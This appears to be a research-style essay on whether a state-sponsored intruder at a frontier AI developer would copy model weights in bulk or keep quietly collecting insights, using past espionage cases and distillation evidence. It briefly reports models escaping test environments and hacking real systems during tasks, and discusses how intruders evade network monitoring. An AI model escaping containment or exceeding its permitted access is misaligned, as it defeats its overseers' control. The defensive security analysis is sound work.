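All these losses are smaller if the intruder would soon have lost access anyway. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) describes state-sponsored intrusions as often going undetected for long periods. But researchers can study only the intrusions that someone found and wrote about, so they miss those still hidden and many that companies ended quickly and never mentioned.

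An intruder can lose access through reorganisations, as well as through routine updates and staff departures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic recently moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build more capable models to safety work. An intruder using one of those employees' accounts might have lost access to the files on how the company trains its models.

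Planned security work is a more serious threat to the intruder. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends). Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

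One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. The intruder's choice depends on whether the security work is real. Suppose it includes a search next month with a 50% chance of finding the intruder. That search alone would cut the value of continued access from 20 months of collection to 10.5. The weights would then have to be worth only 9.3 months of collection to justify stealing them now, down from 17.8.

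The intruder also had some warning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, published on 19 November, reported that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. Someone reading the company's internal messages could have known even earlier. The delay gives Anthropic time to strengthen its safeguards before the next model's weights exist, but the weights of its existing models can already be stolen. If the new safeguards will cover those too, an intruder who wants them has a reason to act before January.

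### What AI hacking tools change

AI is making software flaws much easier to find. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. According to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. An intruder might have been relying on any one of them.

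But finding a flaw does not fix it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws it had found in open-source software. Anthropic had marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The volunteers who maintain much of this software have to check each report, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, rejected 19 of the 34 reports published about it.

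The public record leaves out an important part of the programme, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find and fix flaws in their own products without announcing it, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that repair was still the main bottleneck in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider system of access. Glasswing has therefore probably shortened intruders' stays by less than might be expected from the number of findings. An AI developer is better placed than most companies because it can run its best model on its own code and doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to repair it.

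The same abilities help an expelled intruder get back in. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026, models from several American companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. States can get such abilities without stealing weights. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading American models into its own. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the intruder can also use it to replace the access lost through the theft.

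Both effects weaken the case for staying quiet, because AI makes hidden access less likely to last and easier to replace. Better detection of large transfers strengthens it. If the developer's monitoring leaves the intruder only a 20% chance of copying the weights in full, and an expelled intruder can never return, the weights have to be worth 80 months of collection to justify an attempt. But if the intruder can return after two months, the weights only have to be worth eight months of collection, and the intruder can try again after a failure. Expulsion does little to deter such an intruder, so the developer would have to stop every attempt, and its best hope is to learn from each failed one how to make the next harder.

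## What the weights are worth beside years of code, ideas and data

In the earlier examples, the weights had to be worth at least one to 80 months of quiet collection, depending on the case, to justify a bulk theft. It is hard to judge whether a real model is worth that much, because weights and insights gain and lose value in different ways.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

A thief who takes the weights avoids paying for a training run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an analysis by the American security think tank CNAS, puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. But the thief gains little if an equally good model soon becomes available for free.

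Leading developers now replace their best models every two or three months. According to release dates from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 another 70 days later. OpenAI took 84 days to go from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and another 49 to reach GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

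An old model works as well as it ever did, but its advantage over what a state could use without theft shrinks. The main free alternative is an open-weight model. The best of these are Chinese, so their lag behind the frontier also shows roughly how far behind China's own developers are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the release of each major open-weight model that matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

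A state that copied the weights of Claude Fable 5 on its release day, 9 June 2026, would have had a 148-day advantage before anyone could download a model that beat it on Raschka's index. A few years ago the advantage would have been larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives Llama 2, a downloadable model that Meta released in 2023, a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3, also downloadable, had nearly matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5.

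Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain.

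If a stolen model's advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over five months, its total value is 2.5 times what it is worth in the first month. The intruder with secure access needed weights worth 17.8 months of collection, so in that first month the model would have to be worth about seven times as much as a month of quiet collection. If the advantage lasted eight months, the model would have to be worth about four and a half times as much. With a five-month advantage, an intruder who copies the model three months after its release gets only 16% of the total value.

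These figures apply to a state that wants to be ahead of others. If it wants a model for a particular weapons project, as in Nevo's example, later releases make little difference.

### Why an unreleased model can be worth far more

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An intruder who copies a model four months before its release also has the advantage during those months. If the advantage stays at full size until the release and then shrinks, the total in the five-month example rises from 2.5 times the first month's value to 6.5 times.

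The first month may also be worth much more if the model speeds up AI research. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, point out that coding models can generate training data, write the software developers need and automate the testing of new models. Each improvement then helps with the next. Anthropic's staff already use the unreleased Model 2 for much of this work, and a thief could do the same.

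Suppose that a state's own developers progress at half the pace of the American company, and that a stolen model doubles their pace for six months. They gain the equivalent of three months of the company's progress. To match that, an intruder who stayed hidden and read the company's notes would have to collect half of everything the company learned in those six months, not counting what the state's researchers would have found anyway. If the state's developers worked at only a tenth of the company's pace, a tenth of the company's findings would be enough. The stolen model is therefore worth most to a state that already has a strong research programme.

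A model that finds software flaws is also most valuable while few people have it, because once software makers can use it, they can find and fix the same flaws. But repairs are slow, as Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws shows, so a thief with the same model could probably find many that are still unfixed.

Free models are a weaker substitute for stolen ones in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models when Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested it in July 2026. But open-weight models can already exploit some flaws that someone else has found. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users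 had received the fixes. A state may therefore not need to steal a model to attack people who haven't updated their software, but it has more to gain from stealing one if it wants to find flaws nobody else knows about.

Stealing the weights of a publicly available model can also give the thief restricted abilities. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5 would get hacking abilities that its ordinary customers can't use. Those abilities could stay scarce even after an open-weight model had matched Fable 5 on general tests.

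### The chips needed to run a stolen model

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if a group of chips holds all of the model's weights in memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, plus more to hold the text being processed. Any state capable of the theft could probably obtain that many. A few dozen chips can handle many requests at once, which may be enough for a small team that wants to look for software flaws or design a weapon.

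Using the model across a large research programme costs far more. Nevo quoted a price of half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, an AI agent writing 100 tokens a second costs about $16,000 a year, not counting the text it reads. Ten thousand agents cost about $160 million a year, and a million cost about $16 billion. Prices now vary by model, but the bill still rises in proportion to the number of agents.

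For a state under export controls, getting the chips is the harder problem. CNAS describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. The German broadcaster DW reports that American restrictions led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models with "good enough" technology. The state's developers can't train their own models on chips that are running a stolen one. AI research also needs compute to test ideas as well as to think of them, so a model that proposes experiments faster than the state can run them soon stops adding much.

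A state with few chips could still use a stolen model to plan cyberattacks, but it would gain much less from using it to automate research or serve millions of people.

The gain from stealing a released model can be small. Wildeford and Bearman cite a study by the think tank CSIS, which found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. Stealing a public American model would gain Russia only a few months, because it can already download models that are a few months behind the frontier. It would also still need chips to run the stolen model.

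### Insights are easy to carry and expensive to use

Algorithmic insights are much easier for a state to carry away than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND divide these insights into three broad groups. Some improve a model before or during its main training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Developers apply others after that training, often adding a lot of ability at low cost. The rest make a finished model run faster or give better answers.

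An insight in any of these groups may be tiny. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that someone could give away the idea behind the transformer, the design most current language models use, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights are harder to pass on, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich's team found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

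Insights also exist in many places at once. A training method may be in the code on several machines, in a design document and in the heads of everyone who worked on it. RAND lists 44 ways an adversary might obtain insights. Six of them, such as watching someone's screen or learning from former employees, were not in its earlier work on weights. The 20 experts RAND consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who unintentionally reveal too much. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also show some of it to an employee who shouldn't see it.

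The main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, letting each person see only what their work requires. At the top of RAND's scale for insights, this would involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures interfere with daily work more than protecting a single central file does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target. An intruder who expected this could hope to keep collecting insights long after the weights were out of reach. That is a reason to take the weights first if the theft would not end the intruder's access.

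RAND's figure for 2012 to 2023 gives some idea of what this collection is worth. The compute needed to get the same result halved about every eight months, so a thief whose methods are eight months out of date needs about twice as much compute as the developer. Catching up would be like doubling the number of chips it has. The insights are therefore worth roughly $10 billion to a thief that owns $10 billion worth of chips, but only about $100 million to one that owns $100 million worth.

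At the same rate, one month of progress is worth about 9% more compute. This is an upper limit on what an intruder could gain from a month of theft, because much of the progress came from research that anyone could read. The trend was measured only up to 2023, so the current rate may be different.

Stolen insights can't fully make up for a lack of chips. RAND's researchers report that each year leading developers have increased their training compute about fivefold, while better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times as effective, for a combined 15-fold increase. A thief who obtained every insight but no additional chips would get only the threefold gain.

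Understanding and combining the insights costs money too. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute. As the RAND researchers note, this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. An intruder who read the notes from such experiments would learn which ideas had failed and could avoid paying to test them again. But a method that works on one company's chips and data may not work on another's, so the thief's engineers would still have to run their own tests.

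### What distillation can replace

States and companies can also use distillation to get part of a model's ability without breaking in. CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a rival's model. The rival's model can write new training examples, reveal its reasoning steps, remove errors from existing data, or grade the answers of the model in training. Grading is especially useful for long tasks, such as converting a large program to another language, where only a capable model can tell whether the work is right.

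On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six China-based companies in a joint advisory on distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their AI strategy. They also said that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, but gave no figures.

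The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a more cautious claim than saying the government directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

There is disagreement about how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not invest so much in it if it were not worthwhile. It also cites an estimate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Even a third of that, CNAS says, would be far more than the estimated 6.4 billion tokens in one of the training sets for DeepSeek's R1 model. But the three companies' shares were unequal, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million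 of the 16 million exchanges, according to Wildeford and Bearman. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its ordinary programming, so some of the companies' use of American models was not for distillation.

Wildeford and Bearman consider distillation a serious threat but call the amount of ability it transfers "unclear and disputed". Training on a rival's answers can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training and doesn't always improve the model. One reader complained that most of their article treated distillation as a fairly easy way to transfer abilities, which the reader thought the evidence did not support. CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the gain directly. Analysts would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the model nor the data.

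Kimi K3 offers some indirect evidence that training on a model's answers does not reproduce the model. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, so the data probably came too late for most of the training. When the weights became public later that month, Raschka's index placed Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier, at a level that a closed model had reached before Fable 5 existed. Moonshot may have gained a good deal from Fable 5's answers, but it did not get a copy of Fable 5. This fits an April 2026 memo in which the White House said that distillation does not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

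Even a partial substitute makes stealing the weights less rewarding. Suppose a released model's weights are worth 20 months of quiet collection, and distillation and free models already provide 60% of that value. The theft then adds only eight months' worth, which is too little for the intruder with secure access. An unreleased model worth 20 months keeps its full value because outsiders can't query it. Better defences against distillation make a released model more rewarding to steal. If they cut what rivals can learn from 60% of its value to 10%, the theft adds 18 months' worth and becomes just worthwhile.

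Distillation also has an advantage for a state short of chips, because the American company's computers generate the answers, while a stolen model has to run on the thief's own computers. But a thief can ask a stolen model anything, without filters or the risk of losing an account. The thief could also use the stolen model to train a smaller one that needs fewer chips, as developers already do with their own models.

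### Quiet collection as preparation

The code and ideas an intruder has already collected can make the weights more valuable, because much of a model's performance depends on software outside the weights. RAND's examples of insights include methods that reduce the cost of running a model, and "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. An intruder who has the developer's versions of both can start using a stolen model sooner, and run it on fewer chips, than one who has to develop them from scratch.

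Stolen training methods could also keep the stolen model from falling behind as quickly. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro mainly by training Kimi K3 further. In a little over three months, the gap at release between the company's best open-weight model and the frontier fell from 95 days to 64. A state with both the weights and the developer's latest training methods could try to improve its copy in the same way, if it had enough compute.

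This can change the intruder's decision. Suppose the weights alone are worth 15 months of collection, less than the 17.8 months that the intruder with secure access requires. If a year spent reading the developer's code raises their value by a fifth, to 18 months, stealing them becomes worthwhile, and the intruder keeps what it learned from the code even if it is discovered.

Quiet collection may also yield less over time. In the first months, an intruder can copy code and documents that the developer built up over years, but after that the intruder mostly gets new work. If every future month is worth a fifth less than before, the weights need to be worth only 14.2 months of collection at the old value to justify taking them. Faster research at the developer could offset this decline by making each month's notes more valuable. Otherwise, the case for taking the weights gets stronger the longer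 the intruder stays.

An intruder that keeps its access after stealing a model gains more from the theft, because it can use the developer's newest methods to keep improving the stolen copy. It therefore has reason to wait until the developer is unlikely to notice the copying. Until then, an intruder preparing to steal a model may read much the same code as one interested only in ideas, so a developer that finds someone reading the code cannot easily tell which kind of intruder it has found.

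## What states have done with long-term access

Nobody has published a case in which a state's hackers reached a frontier model and had to choose between copying it and staying hidden. The closest evidence comes from older espionage operations, in which hackers spent months or years inside a network and investigators later worked out how much they took and how they were detected. Investigators or governments blame China for all four state operations below, so they may be a poor guide to what Russia or North Korea would do.

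### Terabytes taken over many months

The Chinese hacking group APT1 stole data in bulk and still kept its access for long periods. Mandiant, an American security firm that investigates break-ins, concluded in *APT1* (2013) that the group was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, and traced its intrusions at 141 organisations since 2006. The unit kept its access to a victim's network for 356 days on average, and for 1,764 days, or nearly five years, in the longest case. It was working normally again about five months after its exposure in 2013.

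Mandiant could calculate the average length of intrusion for only 91 of the victims. At the others, the unit was still active or Mandiant did not know when it had left. The true average is probably higher, because long intrusions were more likely than short ones to be still under way when Mandiant counted. Old traces also disappear, so the unit may have entered some networks well before the earliest date Mandiant could establish.

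The hackers returned to each network from time to time, and at most victims they kept stealing for as long as they had access. The 356-day average therefore measures how long access lasted while the unit was using it, which is closer to Stealth than to Persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model. If the risk was constant, that average implies roughly an 8.5% chance of losing access each month. This is closer to the secure intruder's 5% in the earlier examples than to the insecure intruder's 20%, even though the unit was stealing throughout.

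From one victim, the unit took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data in ten months, more than three times the size of a 2-terabyte model. Spread evenly, that is about 21 gigabytes a day, a rate at which copying the model would take a little over three months. The outbound limit of 33 gigabytes a day, calculated earlier for withstanding a two-month attempt, would not have slowed the unit at that rate. But the total does not show whether the unit sent the data evenly or in a few large bursts, which such a limit would have stopped.

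Mandiant's better-known figure, hundreds of terabytes stolen across all the victims, is much less certain. Mandiant inferred it from the number of victims and how much the unit had shown it could take from one of them. In the detailed account, Mandiant writes only that the unit "likely" stole that much.

The victims' own monitoring rarely recorded or identified the thefts. By the time Mandiant arrived, normal activity had often overwritten the remaining traces, and some victims cared more about securing their networks than about finding out what they had lost. A company can therefore lose terabytes without noticing, and may not learn how much was taken even after it discovers the intruder.

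One of Mandiant's examples suggests why the unit kept coming back. In 2008 the unit broke into a wholesale company, and over the next two and a half years it repeatedly read the email of several executives, including the chief executive and the top lawyer. During that time, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit percentage cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant acknowledges that this may be a coincidence. If it was not, the emails were useful because they were recent, and a single large theft at the start would have missed the later ones.

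APT1 had less reason to be careful than an intruder at an AI developer would. In January 2011 alone, it broke into at least 17 new organisations in ten industries. If one victim noticed a large transfer and expelled it, the unit lost only a small part of its total access. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a state that lost its access to one could not easily replace it.

Mandiant had to weigh a similar loss when it decided to publish. It had watched the unit for years, and it released more than 3,000 technical details that would help other companies recognise the hackers. It expected the unit to change its methods and become harder to track. Mandiant hoped to disrupt the unit's work for a time, and the unit's five-month recovery suggests that this is roughly what happened.

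### Three bulk thefts from one agency

The theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles hiring and background checks for the federal government, is more like a theft of model weights. The hackers wanted a few very large collections of records, each worth far more than anything they could learn from the agency's daily business.

The fullest public account is House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), by the staff of the committee's Republican majority. The committee found two intruders, which it called X1 and X2. Krebs on Security (2016) gives these dates from its timeline:

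| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2014 | The government's computer emergency team warns OPM that data is leaving its network |
| 7 May 2014 | X2 logs in with a contractor's credentials and sets up a way back in |
| 27 May 2014 | OPM expels X1, and X2 stays |
| July to August 2014 | X2 takes the files from background investigations |
| December 2014 | X2 takes 4.2 million personnel records |
| 26 March 2015 | X2 starts taking fingerprints |
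| 15 April 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of X2 |

X2 had access for 343 days, close to APT1's average. According to The Cipher Brief, X2 took the first background files on 3 July 2014, 57 days after getting in. OPM discovered X2 more than nine months later. In between, X2 moved to an Interior Department data centre and took the personnel records stored there.

The background files covered 21.5 million people. The size of the theft is usually reported in people rather than bytes, but if each person's file took up 100 kilobytes, the collection would have been about 2 terabytes, the same as the model in the earlier examples. X2 did not lose its access by stealing these files, the most valuable collection, or by stealing the personnel records five months later.

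X1 took much less data than X2, but OPM learned of X1 much sooner, so the volume taken does not explain which intruder was discovered first. According to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), an outside party noticed X1's data leaving the network and reported it. That data included manuals describing OPM's systems and their main users.

A different clue, an unfamiliar digital certificate, exposed X2. In a letter for the House Oversight Committee (2016), its senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, wrote that equipment OPM had installed to improve its security detected the certificate, which someone was using to communicate with an outside address already known to be malicious. An engineer then found malicious software posing as a McAfee antivirus program. OPM did not use McAfee, so the engineer was certain at once that an intruder had put it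 there. In this case, the small, regular signals that kept the access open gave the intruder away, and a patient collector has to send such signals too.

OPM had watched X1 for two months to learn about it, and decided to expel it when X1 installed software to record what several database administrators typed, which brought it close to the background files. X2 got in during those two months and kept its access after OPM expelled X1. The committee thought that the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated. If they were, the state behind them had protected itself against discovery by keeping a second way in, and it lost very little when OPM expelled X1.

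X2 began taking the background files five weeks after that expulsion. The timing fits two explanations: X2 may have hurried because it had learned that OPM was hunting for intruders, or it may have needed two months to reach the files. The timing is also ambiguous in early 2015, when X2 turned to the fingerprints as OPM was introducing two-step logins. X2 may have been hurrying then too, or the fingerprints may have been next on its list.

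The record of the OPM breach is also incomplete. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that the first traces of hostile activity dated to 2012. OPM kept such poor logs that, in the congressional committee's words, the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the attackers took. Little is publicly known about what X2 did after OPM removed it.

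Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA whom ODNI quotes, expected the background files to be useful to China until the people in them grew too old to matter, whereas a stolen AI model may lose most of its advantage within months. The files also had consequences quickly. The CIA ran its own background checks, so an embassy employee missing from OPM's files was probably a spy. The *Washington Post* reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing.

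An intruder also had less to gain from staying in OPM's network than from staying in an AI developer's. Someone who has copied nearly all of a personnel archive gets relatively few new entries each month, while an AI developer produces new code and ideas all the time. In the earlier calculation, W was high at OPM and continued access was worth little by comparison, so a bulk theft would have made sense even if X2 had expected to be caught. The case is therefore weak evidence that a state would do the same at an AI developer.

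But continued access might also have let the intruders change the records, for example to grant security clearances to people they had recruited. A source in US intelligence raised this possibility with Krebs on Security, but nobody has shown that it happened. An intruder at an AI developer might likewise value the chance to alter code or training data, and would lose that chance if a bulk theft exposed the intrusion.

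### Regular visits to a chipmaker

The intrusion at NXP, a Dutch company that designs chips for cars, phones and access cards, is the closest of these cases to quiet collection at a technology firm. The newspaper NRC revealed in November 2023 that hackers had been in NXP's network from October 2017 to early 2020. According to Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*, which follows NRC's reporting, they came back every few weeks and took chip designs and employees' email. At one visit every three weeks, they would have made about 40 visits. They seem to have returned to collect new material.

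The hackers' visits to NXP's network were quiet, but NRC wrote that they took "large amounts" of sensitive data, as van Gerven relates in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*. It is unclear which designs and software were included. An intruder who takes a moderate amount 40 times can end up with as much as one who takes a great deal once, and no single transfer needs to stand out.

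After two years of caution at NXP, the hackers lost their access because they had also broken into the airline Transavia. The security firm Fox-IT, which was investigating the Transavia attack, noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses and then helped NXP remove the intruders. The earlier calculation included the chance that a theft from one AI developer would end a state's access at others, and this is a real case of an attack on one target ending access at another.

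NXP said little about the breach in public. In its annual report for 2019, it told investors it had learned in January 2020 of a "compromise of certain of our systems". It did not believe the compromise had caused material damage, but it was still working out how much data the intruders had reached, and of what kind. The passage did not mention that a state was suspected or that chip designs were involved. Techzine points out that bad news could have hurt NXP's share price. The hackers lost their access in 2020, but the public did not hear about the theft until almost four years later.

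The group that investigators call Chimera seems to make a habit of staying in networks for a long time. Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms* reports Fox-IT's finding that the group had stayed in one victim's network for as long as three years, collecting data and removing it gradually. The Taiwanese security firm CyCraft had earlier tracked Chimera through a year-long campaign against Taiwan's chip industry. In *Threat Attribution*, CyCraft compared that campaign with the European intrusions Fox-IT described and found 42 of 67 techniques in common. CyCraft was highly confident that the same group was responsible for both, but noted that Chinese groups share tools, which makes them harder to tell apart.

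The NXP case supports one premise of the argument for staying quiet, that a state may value a steady supply of technical work enough to maintain access for years. It does not show that the hackers passed up a bulk theft to stay hidden. A chip company has thousands of designs and no single file that contains most of its value, so they may never have had a tempting bulk theft to pass up. There is also no public report of the group getting back into NXP. It may have failed, not tried, or succeeded without being noticed.

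### A rush before the repair

The attacks on Microsoft Exchange in early 2021 are the best-known example of hackers who were careful at first and then stopped being careful. Exchange is software that organisations use to run their own email. The security firm Volexity reported that by 3 January 2021 someone was using previously unknown flaws in Exchange to read the email of selected targets. On 5 January, a researcher at the Taiwanese firm DEVCORE independently reported two of the flaws to Microsoft.

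The attacks stayed limited for about eight weeks, then spread at the end of February to large numbers of servers around the world. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, a week earlier than planned, and named a Chinese state-sponsored group, Hafnium, as the original attacker. The attacks then grew faster. Within days, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that hackers had broken into at least 30,000 American organisations, many of them small businesses and local governments. In July the United States and its allies blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security, an accusation China denied.

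The timing is what Axelrod and Iliev's model would predict, because the coming patch cut the flaws' Persistence almost to zero. An attacker who knew about the patch would have wanted to use the flaws on every worthwhile target before its release, and afterwards on targets that were slow to install it.

It is less clear whether the attackers did know. Microsoft gave details of the flaws to some of its security partners in late February, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was investigating whether one of them had leaked the information. The security firm ESET found that several other groups had started using the flaws before the repair came out on 2 March, and that more than ten had done so by 10 March. Hafnium may have stayed as careful as before, while less patient groups caused at least part of the rush. Once the repair was out, anyone could compare the old and new versions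 of the software to find the flaws, so much of the later activity is not evidence of the original attacker's plans.

Rivals can make an intruder hurry, just as an approaching repair can. When ten groups know about a flaw, each can expect the others to attract enough attention to get it fixed, so none gains much by being discreet. Two states in the same AI developer's network would have the same reason to hurry.

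On most of the servers, the attackers planted a small program that could let them return after the repair that would otherwise have shut them out. On many servers, there is no evidence that they took anything. In April the FBI obtained a court's permission to remove such programs from hundreds of American computers whose owners had still not done so.

The case therefore supports the idea that intruders use their access more openly when they expect to lose it, though this need not involve a last attempt to copy data. An intruder that learns an AI developer is about to tighten its security might copy the weights at once, consistent with the earlier calculation. Or it might spend the remaining time creating new accounts and other ways in, and keep collecting quietly. A developer that has announced an upgrade should watch for both, and the new accounts may appear before any large transfer.

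### The 2023 breach of OpenAI

Among publicly known break-ins at AI developers, the one at OpenAI in early 2023 most resembles quiet collection, though it may not have involved a state. The *New York Times* revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the design of the company's newest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

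OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not consider the breach a threat to national security. They may well be right, but OpenAI was judging its own breach and had some interest in a reassuring answer. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

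OpenAI has not said how long the hacker had access, how many messages they read, what gave them away or whether they tried to get back in. The hacker never reached the weights, so they never had to choose between copying them and staying hidden. The breach does show that engineers' discussions of new designs are the easiest material to reach. One person with no known government support could read them at a leading developer, and a state would presumably have found it no harder.

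### Why the large thefts went unnoticed

APT1 and X2 are serious counterexamples to the claim that a developer is bound to notice terabytes leaving its network, but that claim depends on particular defences that their victims mostly lacked. OPM had poor visibility into the traffic on its own systems, and monitoring at APT1's victims seldom detected the thefts. If any of the victims capped outgoing data, the cap did not stop the theft.

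An intruder at Anthropic would have to get past outbound limits, which X2 probably did not have to do. The thefts at OPM and from APT1's victims are also more than ten years old, and companies have better tools now. But an organization that knows it is a target can still miss a large transfer. In late 2014, OPM knew that hackers were interested in it and had recently expelled one, yet it missed the theft of 4.2 million records.

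In the calculation, the older cases are most useful for estimating d at a poorly defended victim. X2 carried out two large thefts, of the background files and the personnel records, and kept its access after both. APT1 stole from a victim for about a year on average before losing access. If d were 0.8, as in the example where the developer would probably lock the intruder out, X2 would have had only a 4% chance of keeping its access through both thefts. If d were 0.3, the chance would have been 49%. X2 may have been lucky, and one case is weak evidence, but what happened is easier to reconcile with the lower value of d.

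With d that low, an intruder has little need to choose between bulk theft and quiet collection. APT1 and X2 did both, taking what was valuable when they found it and then staying for more. None of the three published views describes this very well, since each assumes that a large theft seriously endangers the intruder's access.

### The operations nobody has found

All of these intruders were caught, and those who were not may have behaved differently. Suppose that states carry out 100 operations that include a bulk theft and 100 that stay quiet throughout, and that someone eventually discovers half of the bulk thefts and a tenth of the quiet operations. Of the 60 known cases, 50 would involve a bulk theft. Anyone who took those cases as typical would conclude that states choose bulk theft five times out of six, when they choose it half the time.

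The NXP case shows how much detection can depend on luck. The group stayed at NXP for a little over two years, partly because of when Fox-IT happened to investigate the airline Transavia. If the group had left Transavia alone, it might have stayed at NXP for several more years, and the record would lack its clearest example of quiet collection.

When victims don't disclose intrusions, public evidence of them arrives even later. Six years passed between the hackers' entry into NXP and NRC's report, and OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. An intrusion at an AI developer that began in December 2026 and followed NXP's timetable would become public around the beginning of 2033. The lack of a known weight theft is therefore weakest as evidence about the last few years, when the weights have been worth most.

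Investigators can sometimes reconstruct what an intruder took, but they rarely learn what it could have taken and chose to leave. At OPM, X1 came close to the background files, but the agency expelled it before anyone could see whether it would copy them. At NXP, nobody has reported whether the hackers left anything they could have taken.

A developer with good access records that found an intruder in its network could check whether the intruder had ever been able to read the weights, for how long, and whether it had tried to copy them. If the intruder had been able to copy a finished model for months but had kept reading research notes instead, that would be direct evidence that states hold back from copying weights. No AI developer has published such a finding.
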